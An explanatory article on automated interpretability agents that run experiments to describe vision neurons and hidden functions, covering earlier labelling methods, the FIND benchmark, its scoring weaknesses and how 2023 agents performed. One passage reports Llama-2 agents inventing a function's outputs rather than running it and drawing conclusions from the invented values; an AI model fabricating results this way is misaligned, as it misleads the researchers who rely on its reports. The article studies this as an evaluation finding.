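# Automated interpretability agents for vision neurons and functions with known descriptions

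## What is a description of a neuron, and why let an agent run experiments to find one?

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that experiments on part of another computer system to find out what that part does. The agent chooses inputs, runs them, reads the outputs and revises its explanation until it can state in words what the part responds to. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced such agents in 2023, trying them first on small test programs and then on networks that process images. The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Other interpretability researchers had already automated the labelling of network parts, but most of their methods wrote each label from a fixed set of examples without running further experiments.

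### Neurons and their descriptions

A neural network uses many layers of small computing units to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the scene it shows. Each unit, or neuron, takes numbers from the previous layer and returns one number, called its activation for that input. In networks that process images, "neuron" often means one channel of a layer, which is a single pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. A channel produces a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the neuron is active. Averaging the grid gives one activation for the whole image.

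Training, rather than an engineer, determines what a neuron responds to, so researchers have to find it out afterwards. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby. Hernandez and colleagues started from each neuron's exemplars, the inputs in a collection that activate it most, and kept 15 images per neuron with the active region of each one marked. "Grass near animals" is a description of the neuron in their example, and it predicts that a new picture of cows in a meadow should activate the neuron and a picture of an empty lawn should not.

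Many neurons are hard to describe in one short phrase. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts. A description that names only one of them is incomplete.

People want descriptions in words because a large network has too many neurons for anyone to inspect one by one, and words can be searched. Hernandez and colleagues used their descriptions to check what a network relies on. They searched 12 image classifiers, trained on photographs in which every face had been blurred for privacy, for neurons whose descriptions contained words such as "face" or "nose". They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in counterparts trained on ordinary photographs. A few of the 142 appeared to respond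 more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

They also used descriptions to edit a model. They trained a classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in a corner of half the pictures, and then tested it on pictures with a random name in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without the misleading text. About 300 neurons had descriptions that mentioned text, words or letters, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The gain was 3.1 points when they chose how many neurons to delete without using the misleading pictures.

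### Labels from a fixed set of examples

The methods that preceded agents produced one-shot descriptions, meaning they wrote the label in a single pass, from exemplars or from activations on a fixed collection. These methods differ mainly in where the label's words come from.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the words from a list. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, most of them pixel by pixel: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron they marked the image regions that fell in the top 0.5% of its activations. They then compared this region, M, with the region L that carried the label of a given concept, using the score

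IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

the area the two regions share divided by the area that either one covers. The neuron received the label of the best-scoring concept, provided the score exceeded 0.04. That is a low bar, and a neuron that responds to something missing from the list cannot get a correct label at all.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses the same score but labels neurons with logical formulas over the listed concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A search procedure builds each formula one concept at a time. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron previously labeled "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% of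 them polysemantic.

MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, does away with the list. Paid annotators looked at the exemplars of some 20,000 neurons and wrote down what the marked regions had in common, three people to a neuron. The researchers trained a captioning model on these 60,000 phrases. For a new neuron with exemplars E, MILAN returns the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

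The first term measures how likely a person is to describe those exemplars as d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, so that a specific description can beat a vague one. The size of this penalty is controlled by λ, which is set at 0.2.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) describes neurons without annotators by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar numerical representations. CLIP scores every image in a collection against each of 20,000 common English words. The method then labels each neuron with the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations, giving most weight to the images that activate it strongly. It labelled every neuron in five layers of a standard image network in four minutes. In a check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5%.

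The approach reached language models in May 2023, when *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older model GPT-2. GPT-4 read text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The release covered all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, but OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) lists several later methods that extend this one.

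### What exemplars leave undecided

Suppose that all 15 exemplars of a neuron show a dog on grass. The neuron may respond to dogs. It may respond to grass, which happens to be where people photograph dogs. Or it may need both together, rather like the real neuron for grass near animals. All of these hypotheses predict exactly the exemplars that the researcher has in hand, and a better captioner will not help to choose between them. Different pictures will:

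| Test image | If it responds to dogs | If it responds to grass | If it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | high | high | high |
| Dog on sand | high | low | low |
| Grass, no dog | low | high | low |

A polysemantic neuron that responds to either one would have a high activation in every row. Exemplars therefore show what accompanies high activation without establishing its cause.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of text collection can affect what a reader concludes about a neuron. They took neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most in each of four collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages described historical events with dates,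 and those from online novels fitted neither pattern. The neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, though the pattern from any one collection would have looked convincing on its own.

One older remedy is to compute an image from scratch, adjusting its pixels to increase a neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues recommended this because it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. A single computed image suggested that one of their neurons responded to the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set, including some images without eyes, suggested that it responded to the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with much the same texture and colour. But computed images and dataset examples both give people only modest help in predicting the effect of an intervention. *How Well do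 Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* reports an experiment in which participants guessed which of two patches in an image, when covered, would change a neuron's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference pictures, 67% with computed images, and 66 to 67% with examples from a dataset.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest early test of exemplar-based explanations. They drew 300 at random from OpenAI's best explanations, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. To test the first part of the claim, they had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put each into a sentence. To test the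 second part, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them.

On average, a neuron activated in 64% of the cases its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron activated. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the descriptions were informative, but they were often wrong. For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence, failed to activate on "Thursday" in another, and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

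Such explanations could score above 0.8 because OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Random excerpts hardly ever contain "2001", so the mistake almost never shows up and the explanation can get a perfect score. Testing the neuron on a sentence written to include "2001" would reveal the mistake immediately. This is the same kind of test as photographing the dog on sand.

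Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of chosen neurons with the values they take when the prompt mentions the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, while choosing those whose measured activations tracked the concept worked far better. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task, which is evidence against studying single neurons as much as against the descriptions. Vague wording is also part of the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain "related to", and no experiment can settle exactly what "pizza and related food items" covers.

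### Descriptions by experiment

A person unsure whether a neuron responds to the dogs or the grass in pictures of dogs on grass would test it on a picture of a dog somewhere else. An interpretability agent automates that step. An interpreter is any procedure that produces a description of a neuron or function, and an interpretability agent is an interpreter, built on a language model, that chooses its own inputs over several rounds. It proposes one or more hypotheses about what the neuron responds to, chooses inputs that would distinguish between them, observes the activations and revises the hypotheses. It repeats this until it settles on a description to report. In the example, a high activation for a dog on sand would rule out that the neuron responds to grass alone or needs both. The neuron could still respond either to dogs alone or to both dogs and grass separately, so the agent would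 also need to test a picture of an empty lawn.

An agent's backbone is the pretrained model that does its reasoning. It is a language model, or a vision-language model if the agent has to look at images. Unlike MILAN's captioner, it needs no special training on neurons. The agent usually has black-box access to what it studies, meaning it can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see how the system computes them. For a vision neuron, the input is an image and the output is the activation. This access lets the agent test which inputs activate a neuron, but not what the rest of the network does with the activation. To test that, Huang and colleagues had to overwrite values inside the model.

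OpenAI's researchers had already found that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation after seeing the activations. OpenAI acknowledged that even its high-scoring explanations were "simply describing a correlation" and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. It hoped eventually to have models form and test hypotheses as a human researcher would. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) still criticizes earlier descriptions of vision neurons for depending on highly activating samples, and adds a step to verify each proposed concept.

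However, an agent that runs experiments needs several rounds of a large model's work for each neuron, while CLIP-Dissect describes whole layers in minutes. Unlike invented inputs, exemplars are also certain to include something that activates the neuron strongly. An agent that starts from its own guesses may try a dozen images, get a low activation from every one, and learn little.

Two projects from the MIT group that produced MILAN put the idea into practice. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, September 2023) introduced the agent and a benchmark of functions whose correct descriptions are known. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, April 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent for vision models, and cited the results of Huang and colleagues as a reason to experiment before trusting a label.

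## How does FIND test an interpreter on functions whose description is known?

To grade a description of a real neuron, a researcher would need the correct description to compare it with, and nobody has one. Even a thorough study leaves room for doubt. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven lines of evidence that certain neurons in an image classifier detect curves. Among other things, the researchers rotated the pictures that activated the neurons, traced how the network computes the activations from earlier layers, and set the weights of a replacement detector by hand. They still could not fully rule out that some rare, quite different kind of picture activates the same neurons.

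Descriptions published by experts are an unreliable standard for grading an interpreter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of language-model components with those of human researchers. Earlier work had described one component as attending to the previous token (a token is a word or part of a word). On 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that disagreed with the published description might well have been right. The paper also reports signs that the agent's language model had memorized published findings on at least one task. When that happens, agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the agent's experiments worked.

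To build FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), Schwettmann and colleagues started with descriptions, such as "returns the capital of a country", and built a function to fit each one. The interpreter studies the function without seeing its description. FIND has 2,275 such functions, compared with the 19 artificial neuron puzzles on which OpenAI's researchers had tested their method. A program generates most of the functions by random sampling, so anyone can generate new ones whose answers no model could have memorized.

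Each function is a short Python script that the interpreter can run but not read. The interpreter must describe the function in words and, for functions on numbers or strings of letters, also write code that imitates it.

### Four families of functions

| Family | Number | Simple example | Example with a complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | x → ax + b | absolute value of x inside one interval, noise elsewhere |
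| String | 1,000 | reverse: apple → elppa | advance the last letter, then reverse: apple → flppa |
| Entity | 200 | plants and botany | winter sports OR plants and botany |
| Relation | 75 | country → capital | country → capital, except in Asia |

The numeric functions take one number and return another. About 85% of them are atomic, which means they use a single operation, such as a straight line, a sine wave, a square root or the ReLU function max(x, 0) that many neural networks apply inside their layers. The generator gives each one a random scale and offset, both whole numbers between −30 and 30. The remaining 15% are compositions, which add or multiply two of the simpler operations. Real networks learn arithmetic of this sort. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network performs modular addition, the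 arithmetic of a clock face, by using trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation around a circle.

Schwettmann and colleagues make some of the numeric functions harder to interpret in three ways. They add random noise to 15% of the atomic functions, to test whether an interpreter can recover the underlying curve. In 15%, they corrupt part of the number line by replacing the function's values there with ones very close to its overall mean. The interval that marks off the corrupted part may be only 5 to 20 units long, and the interpreter has to find its ends. This imitates a network component that behaves differently on some inputs, for example because of a bias in its training data. They also approximate 15% of the functions with small two-layer networks, each trained on 10,000 points of its function. The interpreter queries the network instead of the formula, so it has to interpret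 a learned approximation, as it would in a real model.

Of the string functions, 30% are atomic and 70% are compositions. The atomic ones perform operations such as reversing, capitalizing or replacing letters. A few come from the letter puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used to study analogy, such as the rule that turns "abc" into "abd". A composition applies one operation to the result of another, and the generator leaves out pairs that cancel, such as reversing twice. The string functions test whether an interpreter can work out a symbolic rule from examples, and are less closely tied to particular findings about neural networks. Since most of them combine two operations, the interpreter usually has to separate their effects.

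The entity functions are the most similar to neurons. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the word is associated with a concept. The 140 atomic functions each use one concept from the public database Wikidata, such as "science" or "arachnids and arachnology". Another 60 respond to either of two concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars, and the neurons for which Mu and Andreas found logical formulas. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in language models too, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

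Relation functions map a word to a fact about it, for example a river to its length, an opera to its composer, or a gemstone to its colour. They imitate modules in the middle layers of language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that these modules can store facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. FIND has 25 relations, each with one intact version and two that return "undefined" on part of their domain. For instance, one version of the country-to-capital function fails for countries in Asia, and another fails for countries in South America. As with the corrupted intervals, a model trained on biased data could have such a gap, and an auditor would want to know about it.

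### A language model in place of a neuron

Ordinary code is enough for the numeric and string functions, but no short program can decide whether "garden" is related to botany. For entities and relations, the script therefore calls Vicuna-13B, an openly available chat model with 13 billion parameters. For an entity function, it instructs Vicuna to return only "1" if the input word is related to the concept and only "0" otherwise.

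The output is the probability of a "1", given that Vicuna answers either "1" or "0". A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and the exponential of the logit is proportional to that token's probability. Writing p₁ and p₀ for the exponentials of the logits of "1" and "0", the function's output is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

The value of s depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.98 when the logit of "1" is higher by 4. Most words therefore produce outputs near 0 or 1, but borderline cases fall in between. For example, an interpreter has to infer the concept "road transport" from outputs such as 0.98 for "car", 0.54 for "scooter", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.001 for "airplane".

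For the benchmark to have a ground truth, Vicuna has to follow its instructions. To check this, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words from people for each of the 140 concepts, such as "humidity" and "atmosphere" for climate. The mean output was 0.85 for these words and 0.08 for random words from other concepts' lists, but related words averaged only 0.38 for "hiking" and 0.40 for "proteins". The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.89 on related words but also 0.71 on unrelated ones, so it is nearly useless as a test. For the relations, Vicuna gave the correct fact 91.2% of the time.

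The known description covers only the instructions the researchers gave Vicuna, and Vicuna's behaviour can depart from them. An interpreter that tests a function carefully may find a wrong capital city or one of Vicuna's own biases. For example, Schwettmann and colleagues describe a function for mathematics that returns a higher value for men than for women. A good interpreter should report such a pattern, but the scoring does not reward it because the researchers did not put the bias there.

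### Scoring code

For numeric functions, the researchers run the interpreter's code and compare its outputs with the true ones. With f as the true function and g as the interpreter's version, the score is the normalized mean-squared error,

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E denotes the average over x from −128 to 128. An interpretation succeeds if the result is below 0.1. Roughly speaking, the typical error then has to be less than a third of the typical size of the function's values.

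Dividing by E[f²] lets the researchers apply the same threshold to functions with large and small values, but it also makes the test much easier for some functions than for others. For example, if f(x) = 5 sin x + 20, an interpreter that misses the wave completely and writes g(x) = 20 has a mean-squared error of about 12.5, while the average of f² is about 412.5. The score is 0.03, which passes easily. Without the offset of 20, an interpreter fails even if its code reproduces the sine wave perfectly except for a sideways shift of slightly more than a twentieth of the period.

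An interpreter can also score well while missing a corruption. Suppose f is the absolute value of x, except between 30 and 50, where it returns values close to its mean of 64. An interpreter that reports the absolute value everywhere gets a score of about 0.008, which passes easily. The same kind of mistake can make the score much worse when the corrupted values are far from the true curve. FIND's prompt for numeric functions includes a separate request for the interval, and Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that other researchers score that answer directly.

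FIND tests an interpreter on string functions by running its code on ten test strings and checking whether each output exactly matches the true one. A single wrong letter counts as much as a completely wrong rule, and an interpreter that identifies the rule but makes a programming mistake gets no credit for identifying it.

### Scoring descriptions in words

Descriptions in words need another kind of test, because two correct descriptions may share few words. Schwettmann and colleagues use what they call a unit test. A language model, the evaluator, reads the interpreter's description and three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the function that the interpreter studied, and the other two come from different functions in the same family. The evaluator picks the pair that best fits the description. If the description is "maps countries to their capitals", the choices might be Germany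 → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For entity functions, the evaluator sees only input words. For a Greek mythology function, the choices might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU".

The evaluator makes ten choices per function, and the description's score is the share that are correct. Guessing would score one third on average. In their examples, Schwettmann and colleagues treat a score above one third as a success for a single function. This is a weak standard, because guessing gets at least four out of ten right about 44% of the time. Averages over many functions are more informative.

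The evaluator is itself a version of Vicuna. GPT-4 read the code of each function and wrote a correct description, and the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on 30,000 unit tests made from these descriptions. They then measured how often several models chose the right pair when the description was correct:

| Evaluator | Strings | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna before fine-tuning | 34.5% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
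| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-tuned Vicuna | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

Fine-tuned Vicuna had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on descriptions of the same functions. The researchers chose not to use GPT-4 mainly because it was expensive to run at this scale and because OpenAI could withdraw a given version, after which nobody could reproduce its scores. They also had three people take each of the same unit tests on descriptions of 25 entity functions and 25 relations. Human and evaluator scores for individual functions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 in both families. The researchers did not run this check for strings, where people would have needed more specialized skills.

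FIND uses unit tests rather than the simpler method of asking a language model whether the interpreter's description agrees with the correct one. Schwettmann and colleagues tried that method with GPT-4 and found it too insensitive to detail. GPT-4 judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" described the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same rule with an exception for South America. A unit test can tell such descriptions apart if it includes the right input. For example, an evaluator choosing between "bus" and "airplane" can tell that "bus" fits "road transportation", but it cannot decide if the description is only "transportation".

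FIND, however, picks the wrong choices at random from other functions, which can hide a description's vagueness, much as random excerpts hid mistakes in OpenAI's explanations. Most of the time the evaluator will see "bus" next to words like "violin" and "glacier", and the vague description will work as well as the precise one. Wrong choices closer to the concept would make the test stricter, but finding them takes more work than random sampling.

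The unit test also penalizes missed exceptions only lightly. For a relation that fails on part of its domain, two of the ten tests come from that part, for example Peru → undefined. A description that leaves out the exception can therefore lose at most a fifth of the score. It may lose less, because the evaluator has to choose an option, and Peru → undefined can still look more like a rule about countries than ruby → red does. Relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than those without, although the agents almost never discovered the exceptions. Schwettmann and colleagues think the light penalty explains this result, and they recommend including more tests from the affected part when testing whether an interpreter notices the exception.

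### Tidy functions and hidden internals

Schwettmann and colleagues regard the abilities that FIND tests as necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretation. An interpreter that cannot recognize a function that maps countries to their capitals is unlikely to succeed on a real network. But an interpreter may recognize such functions and still struggle with a real network, because functions that people design are probably tidier than those that networks learn.

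FIND's entity functions are simpler than real neurons. In FIND, 30% of them respond to two concepts, which is close to the 31% of neurons that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic. But Mu and Andreas looked only at each neuron's highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that about 85% of 128 neurons were polysemantic when inspected over a wider range of activations. Real neurons can also respond to more than two concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in the early layers of language models activate on a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and that the network represents a feature through combinations of such neurons. FIND has nothing comparable. Its entity functions also receive only isolated words or short phrases, whereas a language-model neuron's activation can depend on the surrounding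 text.

Every concept in FIND also has a name already, because it comes from Wikidata. *Zoom In*, however, describes a family of neurons that the researchers had not expected to exist. These neurons activate when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, and they seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of blurred backgrounds. An interpreter that does well on FIND by trying familiar topics might never test for such a pattern.

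FIND also restricts the interpreter to inputs and outputs. MILAN and Network Dissection treat single neurons the same way, but most interpretability research also examines the network's internals. Even when a FIND function is a small trained network instead of a formula, the interpreter in the published experiments could not examine the network's weights. Some later test beds keep this restriction, such as the one in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), which uses hidden programs, formal languages and equations to compare models that only observe data with models that can also choose their own queries.

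Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark has 84 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and each carries out a known program such as counting or sorting. The program determines the correct role of each of 163 components, and an agent may read and overwrite the activations inside. The problem of tidiness returns in another form, because a compiler can translate a program directly into a transformer, but the resulting weights look unlike those of a trained network. Khan and colleagues therefore used models from InterpBench, an existing collection of compiled networks that had been retrained to have more natural weights while keeping the known structure.

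## How well did the first agents recover FIND's functions?

Schwettmann and colleagues introduced the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA) together with FIND. The agent consists of an ordinary language model, a short prompt and one command. In the prompt, they tell the model that a script implements a function and ask it to describe the function by running experiments. The command runs the script on one or more inputs the model chooses and adds the outputs to the conversation. The model can use the command any number of times, and the run continues without human intervention until the model writes its final description.

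The agent learns from its prompt what sort of answer to look for, which narrows the problem considerably, but it still has to find the particular formula or concept. For a numeric function, it learns that it should test values between −128 and 128, that the outputs may be noisy, and that the function may combine several operations or behave differently inside some interval. For an entity function, it learns that the output shows how strongly a word is associated with one or more concepts. The researchers also encourage it to try many kinds of words, including common, obscure, concrete and abstract ones.

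### Scores of the 2023 agents

The researchers tried four backbones available in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 did best in every category.

| Backbone | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, words | Entities, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
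| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The scores for descriptions in words overstate how well the interpreters did, because guessing on the unit tests earns 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on entities, which an interpreter would reach by describing a third of the concepts perfectly and leaving the evaluator to guess on the rest. When people took the same tests on 25 of GPT-4's entity descriptions, they averaged 0.71 and the automatic evaluator averaged 0.66, so the evaluator does not explain the low score.

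Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The number of failures depends heavily on the measure. For string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, but its code scored only 0.23. A description like "reverses the word and changes a letter" is usually enough to tell the right input-output pair from two unrelated ones, but code has to change the right letter in the right way.

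The Llama-2 agents often invented a function's outputs instead of running it. In one example, the hidden concept was journalism. The smaller Llama-2 made up values of 0.8 for "dog", 0.6 for "car", 0.4 for "tree" and 0.3 for "house", and concluded in the same message that the function responded to physical objects. The researchers tried several system prompts to get it to do the task properly, and reported results for the best one. On average, the Llama-2 agents had 1.4 exchanges with each function, GPT-3.5 had 2.1 and GPT-4 had 4.1.

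The agents almost never discovered the gaps in relations, although the researchers had told them to look, partly because even four rounds give an agent little chance of finding an exception. For example, an agent that gets the correct capitals for Japan, France and Egypt has no particular reason to test Peru, so it would miss an exception there.

### Two good examples in ten

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the agent with two other interpreters on the entity and relation functions. The one-shot interpreter saw the function's outputs for ten inputs and described the function from those alone. They call this condition "MILAN", but it used the same general language model as the agent, not the original MILAN captioner. The combined interpreter started with the same ten inputs and could then run its own experiments.

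| Backbone and functions | Agent | One-shot | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, entities | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 did far better on entities when it was given ten ready-made inputs than when it chose its own, and running experiments as well did not improve its results. This is weak evidence against experimentation, because the ten inputs were unusually helpful. They came from lists of related words that people had written for each concept, knowing what the concept was. Two of the ten came from the list for the function under study and eight from the lists for other functions. For the climate function, an interpreter might see high outputs for "humidity" and "atmosphere" and low ones for eight unrelated words, and would then only have to name what the first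 two have in common.

The agent had to find such words by itself. Although encouraged to test obscure words, agents tended to begin with simple ones such as "apple", "dog" and "car". These are reasonable first tests for a broad concept such as food or transport, but when the function is about *The New York Times* or arachnids, a near-zero output for "apple" barely narrows the search. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that narrow search limited the agents, and they recommend treating exemplars as one of an agent's tools. GPT-3.5's results support this conclusion. When it was given the ten inputs, its score on entities rose from 0.39 to 0.88, almost matching GPT-4's.

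A researcher studying a real neuron has no word list written by someone who already knows the answer. The closest substitute is a set of the neuron's exemplars, which also gives an agent a starting point. But exemplars can share irrelevant features, such as grass in pictures of dogs, which the human-made word lists largely avoid.

Relations were easier for GPT-4 to explore without help, probably because an answer such as "Lima" reveals much more about the function than an association score of 0.98 does. Experiments also helped more here, raising GPT-4's score from 0.74 to 0.92, which makes sense if two examples often fit several rules. For instance, a function that maps one city to France and another to Brazil could be returning the country each city is in or a country whose language people speak there. Testing a few more cities would distinguish the two.

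FIND's unit tests may also understate the benefit of experimenting on entities, because they score a vague one-shot description almost as highly as the more precise one an agent might reach after several more rounds. The evaluator scored only 0.98 with the correct descriptions, so an interpreter at 0.89 had little room to improve.

### From "car" to ground vehicles

Schwettmann and colleagues published two of GPT-4's dialogues in full. In one, the hidden concept is road transport, and the agent tests 25 words in four rounds:

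| Round | Words tested | Outputs above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13 |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 |

By chance, one of the six everyday words the agent tests in the first round is a vehicle. It does not follow this up at once, and four of its six words in the second round name emotions. After seeing the output for "bicycle", it proposes that the function responds to objects related to transport. It then tests forms of transport, and several score low, with "boat" scoring almost nothing and "train" very little. The agent narrows its hypothesis to ground transportation and checks it with two ground vehicles (a motorcycle and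 a scooter) and three other vehicles (a helicopter, a submarine and a spaceship). It then stops and describes the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

This is a good answer, and it came from experiments that could have proved the agent wrong, but it is slightly off in two ways. Trains travel on the ground, but the function returned only 0.13 for "train", so "road vehicles" would have fitted the agent's data better. Road transport also includes things that are not vehicles. The agent never tried "highway" or "traffic light", so it could not tell whether the function responds to them. All of its later test words were either vehicles or unrelated to transport.

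### A drop in the wrong place

The other dialogue concerns the numeric function

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1 around zero. With these constants, f stays at about 9.7 for most negative and small positive x, falls steeply around x = 5.7, and then stays at about 0.7.

The agent begins at the edges and the centre of the permitted range and gets 9.7 at −128 and at 0, and 0.7 at 128. It tries six more values and sees that the function changes between −50 and 50. It then tests every whole number in that interval, which is the right experiment. The results clearly show the drop, from 8.05 at x = 5 to 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

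But the agent misreads them. It reports that the function falls between −6 and 0, adds that there is some noise, though there is none, and writes code that amounts to

g(x) = 9.7 for x ≤ −6,
g(x) = 9.7 − 9((x + 6)/6)² for −6 < x ≤ 0,
g(x) = 0.7 for x > 0.

It may have lost a minus sign along the way. Whatever the cause, the code contradicts measurements that the agent already had:

| x | True value | Agent's code |
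|---|---|---|
| −6 | 9.70 | 9.70 |
| −3 | 9.70 | 7.45 |
| 0 | 9.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 8.05 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At x = 0 the error is as large as the entire drop. Yet the code would pass FIND's test for numeric functions. Over the range from −128 to 128, its mean-squared error is about 2.03 and the mean of f² is about 49.2, which gives a normalized error of about 0.041, well under the threshold of 0.1. (This is a calculation from the two formulas and not a score published by Schwettmann and colleagues.)

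The code passes because it is wrong only for inputs between about −6 and 8, roughly a twentieth of the range, and the flat stretches on either side dominate the average. By the same calculation, an agent could describe f as a sudden jump from 9.7 to 0.7, misplace the jump by 16 units in either direction, and still pass. That may be good enough for a rough picture of the function, but an auditor who needs to know where its behaviour changes would get the wrong answer from an interpretation that FIND counts as a success.

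The agent also tested no inputs between −100 and −50 except the two endpoints. If the researchers had corrupted the function between −90 and −70, as they did to intervals of this size in other FIND functions, the agent would have missed the corruption.

### Hidden rules and later models

Later benchmarks use other kinds of hidden functions and rules, so their scores are not directly comparable with FIND's. But they test the same abilities, and their results suggest that the newest models run much longer and better experiments than GPT-4 did in 2023. These models still have difficulty choosing a test that would expose a wrong hypothesis.

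The task most similar to the entity functions is a word game in *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026). The player sees three words that belong to a hidden category, proposes three more words at a time, and learns whether they fit. The player has 20 turns to name the category. Since every game begins with relevant examples, the player doesn't have to work out where to start, and mostly has to choose what to test. *FALSIFYBENCH* makes this hard by drawing the first three words from a narrower category than the hidden one. For example, the words might be a bat, a bird and a primate when the hidden category is "animal".

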